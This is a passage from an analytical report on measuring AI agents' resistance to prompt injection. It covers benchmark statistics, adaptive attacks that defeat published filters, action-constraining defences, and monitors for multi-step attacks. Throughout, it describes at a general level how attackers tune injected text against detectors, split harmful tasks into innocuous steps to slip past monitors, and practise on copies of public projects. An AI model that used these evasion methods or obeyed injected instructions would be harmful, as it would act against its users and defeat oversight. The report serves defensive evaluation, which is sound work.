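In an invented suite of two scenarios, attacks never work in the first and work half the time in the second, so the average rate is 25%. Applying the formula to that average gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, for four attempts. The attacker's actual chance is zero in the first scenario and 94% in the second, an average of 47%. With unlimited attempts, the formula approaches 100%, while the true average never exceeds 50%. The correct method is to compute 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k* for each scenario *i* and then average the results. When attempts within each scenario are independent, the shortcut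 never gives a lower figure than this, and it overstates the average more as the scenarios' success rates become more unequal.

In the browser suite, successful attacks on Sonnet 5 were scattered across scenarios. The formula predicts at least one success in about 12 of the 129 scenarios after ten attempts, close to the actual nine. For Opus 5, it predicts about 40, but the actual number was 11.

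The average can also understate the risk to a particular user. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time on average, but about 43% of the time in 11 of the 129 scenarios. If the rate were the same in each of those 11, an attacker who made five attempts in any one of them would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A business whose daily work resembles one of the 11 is in much more danger than the average suggests, and one whose work resembles the other 118 is probably in less.

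Anthropic reports results on the Gray Swan benchmark as the chance that an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The next table compares its July figures for 15 attempts with the rates the formula gives from the single-attempt rate. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Model | One attempt | Formula's estimate for 15 attempts | Reported for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
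| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding may explain part of the gap for the two Claude models, whose single-attempt rates are very low, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks on that model must have been concentrated in some scenarios. The headline rate also depends on the choice of *k*. Anthropic published both 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5, but could truthfully have reported either one alone.

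What counts as an attempt also differs between suites. If a tester runs one attack ten times, the variation in results comes from the model's randomness. If the tester runs 15 different attacks, which is possible in a suite with about 40 per scenario, the results also depend on how varied the attacks are.

### The same model in July and September

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but the test had changed. The September version was larger, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave its standard safety classifiers on. When one of these classifiers detects a possible cyberattack, the request automatically falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

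The added attacks are the more likely cause of the rise. The result for Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, rose by nearly the same proportion between the two versions, from 2.8% to 6.5%. Older models answered 60% of Fable 5's requests in the September test, but attacks succeeded slightly less often in those cases (1.13%) than when Fable 5 answered directly (1.43%). Anthropic doesn't give this breakdown for Opus 5, so the fallback to older models may still have contributed to its result.

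The breakdown of Fable 5's runs implies an overall rate between 1.13% and 1.43%, but Anthropic's chart gives 0.6% for a single attempt. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, which could arise if the chart weighted each scenario equally and the breakdown weighted each run equally. If so, the choice of averaging method can change even a single-attempt rate, the simplest of the measures, by about a factor of two.

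Fable 5.1 did best in September, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. That figure is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs and averages over different kinds of work. The rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use, so a suite with more screen-based scenarios would have given a worse overall result for the same model.

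The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's probes against injection, but tested the others through their public services, which may include their own protections. The Claude models' lead is too large to dismiss, though it was measured on this set of attacks.

The September version of the browser suite had 110 environments instead of 129, and here Opus 5's attack success rate fell. Without the probe and classifier, it went from 3.70% to 2.09% of attempts, and from 11 of 129 scenarios to seven of 110. This doesn't show that Opus 5 improved, just as the Gray Swan figures don't show that it got worse. Results from two versions of a suite are comparable only if the tester runs the same models on both, or at least reruns the old models on the new version, as Anthropic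 did here for Opus 5.

### The Trajectory Labs test and the missing baseline

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it cited a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were public on 17 July 2026. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, so it could not have trained its models or tuned its classifier on them. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

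Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and presents this as evidence that combining several defences is effective. But Trajectory Labs also ran the Claude models in a mode that lets the agent act without permission checks or added safeguards, where attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, two of the 2,160 attempts succeeded.

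Auto mode therefore had about two attacks left to stop, and even a classifier that approved everything might have got the same perfect score. If the true success rate were 0.09% and attempts were independent, any one model would resist all 720 attempts about half the time, and all three models would do so about one time in seven. The test is good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these models, but it provides almost no evidence of how much auto mode adds, because nearly all the attacks fail without it.

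The same test tells us more about OpenAI's safeguard, Auto-review, because enough attacks succeeded without it for a reduction to be measurable. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts (137) in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% (42) with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole reduction.

Most of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's products must come from the agents' own models and not from the systems that check them, because GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review did much worse than the Claude models did with no safeguards at all. Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning level and the Claude models at a high one, so a lack of reasoning effort probably doesn't explain OpenAI's result.

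The attacks' origin may partly explain the low Claude rates. They were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the test faced attacks transferred from another model. Anthropic has spent months studying and correcting Opus 4.7's weaknesses, while OpenAI had no such reason to work on them. This could make the attacks less effective against Opus 4.7's successors than against OpenAI's models, even though they were designed for a Claude model. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that beat a robust Claude model also worked well on other companies' models. The low Claude rates could therefore reflect the repair of known weaknesses as well as a more general resistance, and this test cannot separate the two.

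Trajectory Labs did not test the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, because it connected both products to the browser through the same tool of its own. It also did not develop new attacks against Opus 5 or auto mode. It used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced, and Anthropic notes that the newer version could change the results.

Anthropic's browser suite offers a better baseline. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, or about 380 times. With auto mode, none succeeded. On Opus 4.8, successes fell from about 400 to one. Reductions this large are strong evidence that the probe and classifier stop attacks like those in the suite, though zero successes in a limited number of attempts doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

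Users can't choose this baseline, because Claude Cowork always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic switched them off only for the test. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the probes and the classifier. Someone deciding whether to turn on auto mode in Cowork would also need results with the probes on and the classifier off, and Anthropic's browser results don't include that condition.

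### Saturation

A suite is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which also drew its attacks from a large public competition, reached this point in 2026. Anthropic retired it after Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The change came with Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic tested for resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark. The Gray Swan benchmark has since taken ART's place. OpenAI wrote in July that its latest models had also saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

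A near-perfect score on a fixed suite may mean that models have become much harder to attack, or that the suite's attacks are out of date. Developers study published attacks and train against similar ones, while attackers move on to methods that the suite doesn't contain. Dziemian and colleagues think this problem is worse for security tests than for tests of ability, because attacks and defences both change quickly. They therefore plan to hold new competitions every quarter.

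A suite can be saturated in one configuration and still distinguish models in another. In the July browser test, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 with auto mode, so the suite could not rank them. With the safeguards off, their attack success rates ranged from 0.93% to 29.7%. A vendor that published only the results with auto mode would have hidden this thirtyfold difference, which matters to any customer who uses the models without it.

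Adding new attacks to a test suite makes it possible to tell models apart again, at least for a time. In July, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 all scored between 2.0% and 2.8% on the Gray Swan benchmark. After nine scenarios and roughly 670 attacks were added in September, the Claude models' scores ranged from 1.0% to 6.5%. But Fable 5.1 was already near the limit of what the enlarged version could measure when Anthropic first reported on it, as attacks had succeeded in only five of more than 7,000 runs.

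Other suites may also have become too easy for newer models. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only benchmark known to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to selected users in late October. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result illustrates how a model can have no recorded failures on the other known suites and still fail on attacks its developer hadn't seen.

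## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows that a defence stops attacks its developers could already have known about. Anthropic warned in its September 2026 system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Static and adaptive tests also measure different quantities. A static test estimates the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks against a defence. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack with the highest success rate that they can find in the tries available. The average can be close to zero even when one attack almost always succeeds. An instruction can be worded in many ways, and the attacker needs only one that works.

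Suppose one wording in a thousand gets past a detector. A static test with 100 randomly chosen wordings has about a 90% chance of finding none that get through. An attacker who keeps trying wordings at random will need about 1,000 tries on average to find one, and far fewer if the attacker can learn from each blocked attempt what to try next.

An optimised attack is adaptive only if it takes account of the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in a setting the researchers called non-adaptive. They optimised attacks against Google's Gemini 2.0 with no defence in place, then ran the same attacks with each defence added.

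### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

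The attacks used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human effort. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and largely kept the test from the paper that introduced the defence. The results therefore can't be used to rank the defences.

Three of the defences rely on training. One, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. There, training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's joint training of attacker and defender models resembles this approach.

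Four of the 12 were filters (input probes, as this report uses the term): Meta's Prompt Guard 2, Google's Model Armor, a detector from Protect AI, and PIGuard. The table shows how they performed with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Filter | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
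| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best against both attacks, but with it the agent completed only about half as many user tasks as with no filter. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard flags many harmless tool results. Prompt Guard 2 hardly affected the agent's usefulness but did little to stop the static attack. For Protect AI's detector, the researchers left out some attacks aimed at stealing a secret, because the detector had flagged the secret itself as an attack and deleted it.

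The adaptive column shows the share of about 80 scenarios in which an automated search found at least one successful attack within 800 queries. The static column shows results for a single fixed attack, so the extra tries explain part of the difference. They can't explain all of it, because a detector like PIGuard gives the same text the same score each time, so repeating a blocked attack wouldn't help. The searches also rarely needed all 800 queries. Most stopped improving after 100 to 200, and the medians in the table are far lower, though they exclude scenarios where the search failed.

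After each query, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which most attackers wouldn't see because commercial products normally keep them private. But an attacker can download Meta's detector and test attacks on their own copy.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to know how the defence works. MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with a full description.

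With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never succeeded even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether a filter helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence. Prompt Guard 2 left that rate unchanged, while Model Armor lowered it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a wider defence.

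More than 500 people also attacked a selection of these defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defence was active. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most individual submissions failed. In the Prompt Guard 2 challenge, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions worked, depending on the agent's model.

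### Attackers with more access and with less

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases, using two small open models as agents. The attacker had full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every combination of agent and defence tested. One defence, a detector from Protect AI, flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

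Few attackers have this kind of access to a commercial agent. The comparison also doesn't measure how much each defence still helped, because the defended agents faced adaptive attacks while the undefended agents faced only the original ones. One of the two agents, based on Llama 3 8B, followed only 9% of the original injections without any defence, and this low rate was due as much to weak attacks as to any resistance in the model.

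*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, which sees only how often an injection succeeds. It doesn't know which defence is active or what the user asked, and it has six rounds to revise the planted text using a language model. The same text also has to work for several user requests, since someone who plants an instruction in a hotel review can't know what the reader's agent will be doing.

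This attacker still did better than the static attack against many of the ten defences in the study. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked the static attack completely, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. With no defence it succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still prevented nearly half of its successes. The adaptive attack also raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%.

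The 28.0% in this study and the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found for PIGuard measure different things. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 texts worked in it, while Ma and colleagues report how often the attacker's chosen text works across user requests. The agents' models also differed. A buyer would need Nasr and colleagues' kind of figure to judge the risk from a patient attacker with a particular target, and Ma and colleagues' kind to judge the risk from a stranger who plants a single text and waits for an agent to read it.

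Ma and colleagues also found that the risk depends on the user's request. They sorted tasks by how much the user leaves for outside content to decide. A request to change an address leaves nothing open if the user gives the new address in full. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and the payee open, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the actions themselves open. The adaptive attack against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open.

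When the user lets the agent choose what to do, a planted instruction can look like ordinary data, so a detector that searches for instructions has less to detect. A test suite made up mostly of precise requests will therefore overstate such a detector's reliability for users who delegate freely.

### Two attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios

Most of these results concern research defences, small detectors or older models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports a test of current commercial models with the company's own probes. The test used two versions of Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Both versions attacked the same models in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

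Gray Swan trained the earlier version on these scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive, but the attacks on the newer models were transferred from the older ones. The stronger version trained for longer on a more diverse set of attacks, again using the 40 test scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

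| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 2.05% (18) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 2.42% (20) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 0.39% (11) | 18.21% (40) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% (29) | 84.94% (40) | 0.42% (12) | 17.00% (40) |
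| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 0.09% (5) | 15.76% (35) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% (4) | 40.30% (40) | 0.20% (7) | 37.51% (40) |

Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no probes, the stronger attacker raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93%, or from roughly 215 to 7,270 successes in 8,000 attempts. With the probes on, the rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 11 to all 40. Both versions of the attacker made the same number of attempts, so extra tries can't explain the change.

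Gray Swan deliberately changed only the attacker between the two tests, but the share of requests that fell back to an older model also changed for at least one model. Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses for Fable 5.1 in the first test and about 64% in the second. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 without probes in the second test came through one of these fallback responses, so the 56.87% attack success rate describes the product as configured, not the model alone. Sonnet 5 is a cleaner comparison because it had no fallback in the first test. Its attack success rate without probes rose about 65-fold with thinking on and nearly 270-fold with thinking off.

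The models also ranked differently against the two attackers, so a customer who chose a model or setting based on the weaker attacker's results could have chosen badly. Without probes, the weaker attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5 with thinking, but the stronger attacker succeeded much more often against Opus 5. The order of these two models also reversed with probes. For Sonnet 5 without probes, turning thinking on appeared to raise the weaker attacker's success rate slightly, but it halved the stronger attacker's.

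Sonnet 5's lead should also be treated with some caution. Anthropic doesn't say which models Gray Swan used to train the stronger attacker. If they were more like Opus 5 than Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5 may have done better because the attacker hadn't practised on similar models. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the probes were on during training. If they were off, the attacker hadn't adapted to them, as in Google's non-adaptive test, and an attacker that had might do better than 18.21%. The test didn't include the action classifier, so it doesn't measure auto mode as a whole.

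In July, Anthropic reported rates of 0.56% and 0.18% for Opus 5 against the earlier attacker, depending on the configuration. By September, Gray Swan had corrected an error that left thinking on in runs labelled as having no thinking, and the test had begun to include fallback to older models. Either change may help explain why the earlier attacker did better in September, but any effect they had was small compared with that of the stronger attacker.

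Anthropic will use the stronger attacker as its main coding test. The September card has no equivalent test for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For those agents, an attacker optimised on 14 test scenarios succeeded in 0.07% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.18% on Opus 5 with thinking. The coding results are a reason to treat these figures as provisional.

### How realistic these attackers are

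Anthropic says the stronger attacker reflects a "highly permissive threat model" rather than the attackers it expects in the real world, but it still considers this a useful stress test. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

The number of attempts matters less when 90.93% of them succeed, because the attacker seldom needs a second one. Even if Shade had improved during each run, so that all its failures came first, it would have failed only about 18 times per scenario on average before succeeding every time. The number of attempts matters more with the probes on, where most attempts failed, and more still for the earlier attacker, which needed many tries to break 27 scenarios at a success rate of 2.68%.

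An attacker also doesn't have to make every attempt on the same person. Anthropic's card points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises them. Sending a thousand emails makes discovery more likely, but many of the agents may have acted before anyone notices. The attacker can also practise on their own account without alerting the intended victim, although the vendor might notice if it monitors for this.

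Training on the test scenarios is the more serious concern, because an attacker that has learned the quirks of 40 scenarios may do badly in a new one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested for this in January 2025 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI describes how it worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tried them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they weren't designed for.

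Attackers in that study didn't need to know the user's exact request, or even which kind of workplace the agent was in. They did know which model they were attacking, but a real attacker can often guess this. The model dates from October 2024, and newer ones have had far more training against injection, so attacks on them might not carry over between tasks as easily.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that some attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked across scenarios and models because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. The attacker in *AutoDojo* got past PIGuard without knowing the request or the defence in 28.0% of cases on one model, but only 4.6% on another.

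The reply is therefore partly right. The 90.93% rate is for an attacker that had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, and an attacker new to the system would probably succeed less often. How much less often is unknown, because Anthropic's card doesn't report the stronger attacker's results on scenarios it hadn't trained on. CAISI's method of holding back some tasks would measure the difference with little extra work.

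Attackers may also find it easier to practise on coding agents than on most other agents. Many developers use the same agent with its default settings and ask it to install the same public software. Someone who controls a public project can copy it, run the agent on the copy with the likely request, and revise the injected text until the attack works. An attacker targeting one company's private systems has much less to practise on.

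When CAISI repeated attacks for five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The rise would have been much larger if every goal had been equally easy. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because running a malicious program is more serious than sending a harmless email.

### Defences enforced outside the model

Software that limits an agent's actions doesn't have to recognise an attack, so the attacker's wording should matter less. Some designs make the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. They added that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

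Ma and colleagues included four defences that constrain actions. One of them, Progent, checks each tool call against explicit rules about which tools and details are allowed. On GPT-4o mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent. Three of the four defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, didn't show the large gap between precise and open-ended requests that the filters did.

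DRIFT restricts the agent to a planned series of tool calls, but it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues found that their attack generally did better against action-constraining defences that include a learned component like this one. ROPE and CaMeL instead track where each piece of information came from. ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Rewording an attack doesn't change its origin, so these two systems should resist rewording as long as their rules are correct.

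Several of the researchers have a stake in these results, because some of them built ROPE and two also worked on DRIFT. But the same two helped build PIGuard, which did badly, so the comparison doesn't simply favour their own work.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary task completion on four of the five models. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points. Two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model.

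*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent separately. By default, Progent uses a language model to write its rules and update them during the task, so the researchers designed an attack to get that model to permit a harmful action. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

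An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one is probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote one attack by hand and didn't optimise it, whereas the attacks that broke the filters were revised many times during a search.

The test was also small, with eight user tasks in each of three environments. In one environment, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers ran everything three times with nearly identical results, but repeating the same tasks doesn't show how Progent would do on others. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this type of defence, and they say the result is consistent with Progent being harder to break but doesn't establish it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

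The *AutoDojo* comparison is stronger evidence because the same attacker faced both kinds of defence and had six rounds to improve. It suggests that limits on actions work better than filters against an attacker who adapts, at least when that attacker has a small budget and no knowledge of the defence. Neither study tested an attack with close to the 800 queries per scenario that Nasr and colleagues used on the filters, or one optimised with access to the model's internals.

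Limits on actions can't prevent every harm. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such limits don't stop an injection whose only effect is a misleading summary. The limits are also poorly suited to tasks in which outside text has to determine the action, such as reading an email and adding any meeting request to a calendar. Some systems, including CaMeL, ask the user to approve such steps, but users who receive many requests tend to stop reading them.

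## Attacks spread over several steps

An action classifier decides whether the agent's next action should run, but harm can also come from a series of actions that each look ordinary. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant asked by a user to summarise an internal sales report. Later requests may ask for individual customers' records, claim that a manager has approved this, or ask the assistant to send the data outside the company. Each request could be legitimate in some office, so whether the last one is safe depends on the earlier ones. In an indirect prompt injection, files and messages that the agent reads would supply some of the later requests.

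### Judging one action or the whole sequence

Auto mode's classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls, but it judges only the next action, and blocking that action doesn't undo the ones that have already run. Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier, and these may contain the only evidence that several steps belong to one attack.

In principle, a longer attack gives a classifier more chances to stop it. If the classifier had an independent 50% chance of catching each step, a seven-step attack would get through less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷). But if the steps look exactly like ordinary work, the classifier will block them only as often as it blocks ordinary work. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would stop a seven-step attack of this kind about 3% of the time (1 − 0.996⁷). A stricter classifier would stop more of these attacks, but would interrupt legitimate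 tasks of the same length just as often.

Fixed rules can have the same weakness if they apply to one action at a time. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against hand-written rules. Those rules don't trigger when someone splits a harmful task into calls that are each permitted.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much seeing the whole history helps a monitor. They built about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. In some, a malicious user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests; in others, a tool result contains an injection. The researchers compared monitors that wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

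Google's Gemma 4, used as the monitor, caught 78% of the split-up tasks and 82% of the injections when it saw only the agent's current message. Those figures rose to 94% and 99.7% when it also saw the earlier conversation. For injections, the history helped only when the monitor used it to judge the agent's action. When asked instead whether the tasks together showed a harmful intent, the monitor caught 96% of the split-up tasks but did little better than chance on injections. The harmless transcripts in that comparison also contained injections, which the agent had refused, so only the agent's behaviour distinguished the two groups.

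Catching an attack is also less useful if the alarm comes at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the attacker's goal. For split-up tasks, the best monitor's first alarm fell in that window only 50% of the time. Most of the other alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm may prevent the harm, but it also stops an agent that hasn't yet done anything wrong.

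Pramod and colleagues say their results don't show how monitors would perform against a deliberate adversary. They cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and the only one that caught it kept track of suspicion as it built up.

### Why one planted instruction doesn't test this

Dziemian and colleagues say the competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark didn't cover attacks that escalate over several turns, because each scenario had a single place for the attacker's text and the agent responded in a single turn. The agent could make several tool calls during that turn, but the attacker couldn't add anything in response.

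This kind of test gives an input probe one hostile text to detect, and often gives an action classifier one clearly harmful action to block. A defence could get a perfect score without being able to connect separate steps. In the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues built, the median span from the first harmful commitment to the completed goal was two messages for the injections, which came from AgentDojo, and ten for the split-up tasks.

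### Fifteen attempts against a model that starts afresh

A multi-turn test may give an attacker many separate attempts, or it may let one attack unfold over many steps. Each separate attempt is a complete attack, and a failed one needn't leave any trace in the agent's next session. In a multi-step attack, the earlier steps remain in the session and prepare the later ones. Limiting or monitoring attempts helps against repeated attacks, but a multi-step attack requires a defence that can judge the steps together.

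*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studies repeated attack attempts using a benchmark of 21 scenarios, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Eleven scenarios involve indirect injection, six involve leaks of private data, and the others include approving unsafe code and revealing internal instructions. In each scenario, an attacking model writes text for a defending model to process. A program checks whether the defender's answer breaks a specific rule, for example by including a protected password.

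Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. The researchers ran every pairing five times per scenario, for 945 contests in all. Each contest ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and feedback from the scoring program, but the defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

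The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found three successful attacks in 945 contests. Attacks succeeded in 108 contests within 15 rounds, and the rate was still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The count also depends on the scoring rule, and it rose from 108 to 152 when the researchers searched the whole answer for forbidden content rather than only selected parts.

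The attackers did better partly because they learned from earlier rounds. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their previous attempts and the defender's answers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36, although they still had 15 attempts each. The main results also suggest that attackers learned. If each round had independently had the first round's success rate, attackers would have succeeded in about 5% of contests, less than half the actual figure. This comparison is rough because there were only three first-round successes, so the separate experiment is better evidence.

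The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Of the 25 successful attacks against Opus 4.6, 17 came from two scenarios, one about protecting a previous user's password and one about drafting replies to support tickets. In a larger rerun of the password scenario, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Opus 4.6, 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 against Gemini. In a scenario where attackers claimed false authority to get a paper accepted, they succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini but never against Opus.

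The success rate also depended on which model was attacking. Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, compared with 12.1% for Gemini and 5.4% for GPT-5.4. Testing only with GPT-5.4 would have made all three defenders look much safer.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple model-side defence, a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main material over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false authority but made no difference in the password scenario.

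These results don't show how the three models would perform in a finished product. The defenders had no tools and carried out no actions, so an action classifier would have had nothing to classify. The scoring program also gave the attackers feedback that a real attacker might have to infer.

In another experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each time and 31% when it remembered the earlier rounds. A record of failed attempts probably makes the next one look more suspicious. An attack made of ordinary-looking steps would leave no record of failures, so this result doesn't show that memory protects against that kind of attack.

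### Tests of attacks that need several steps

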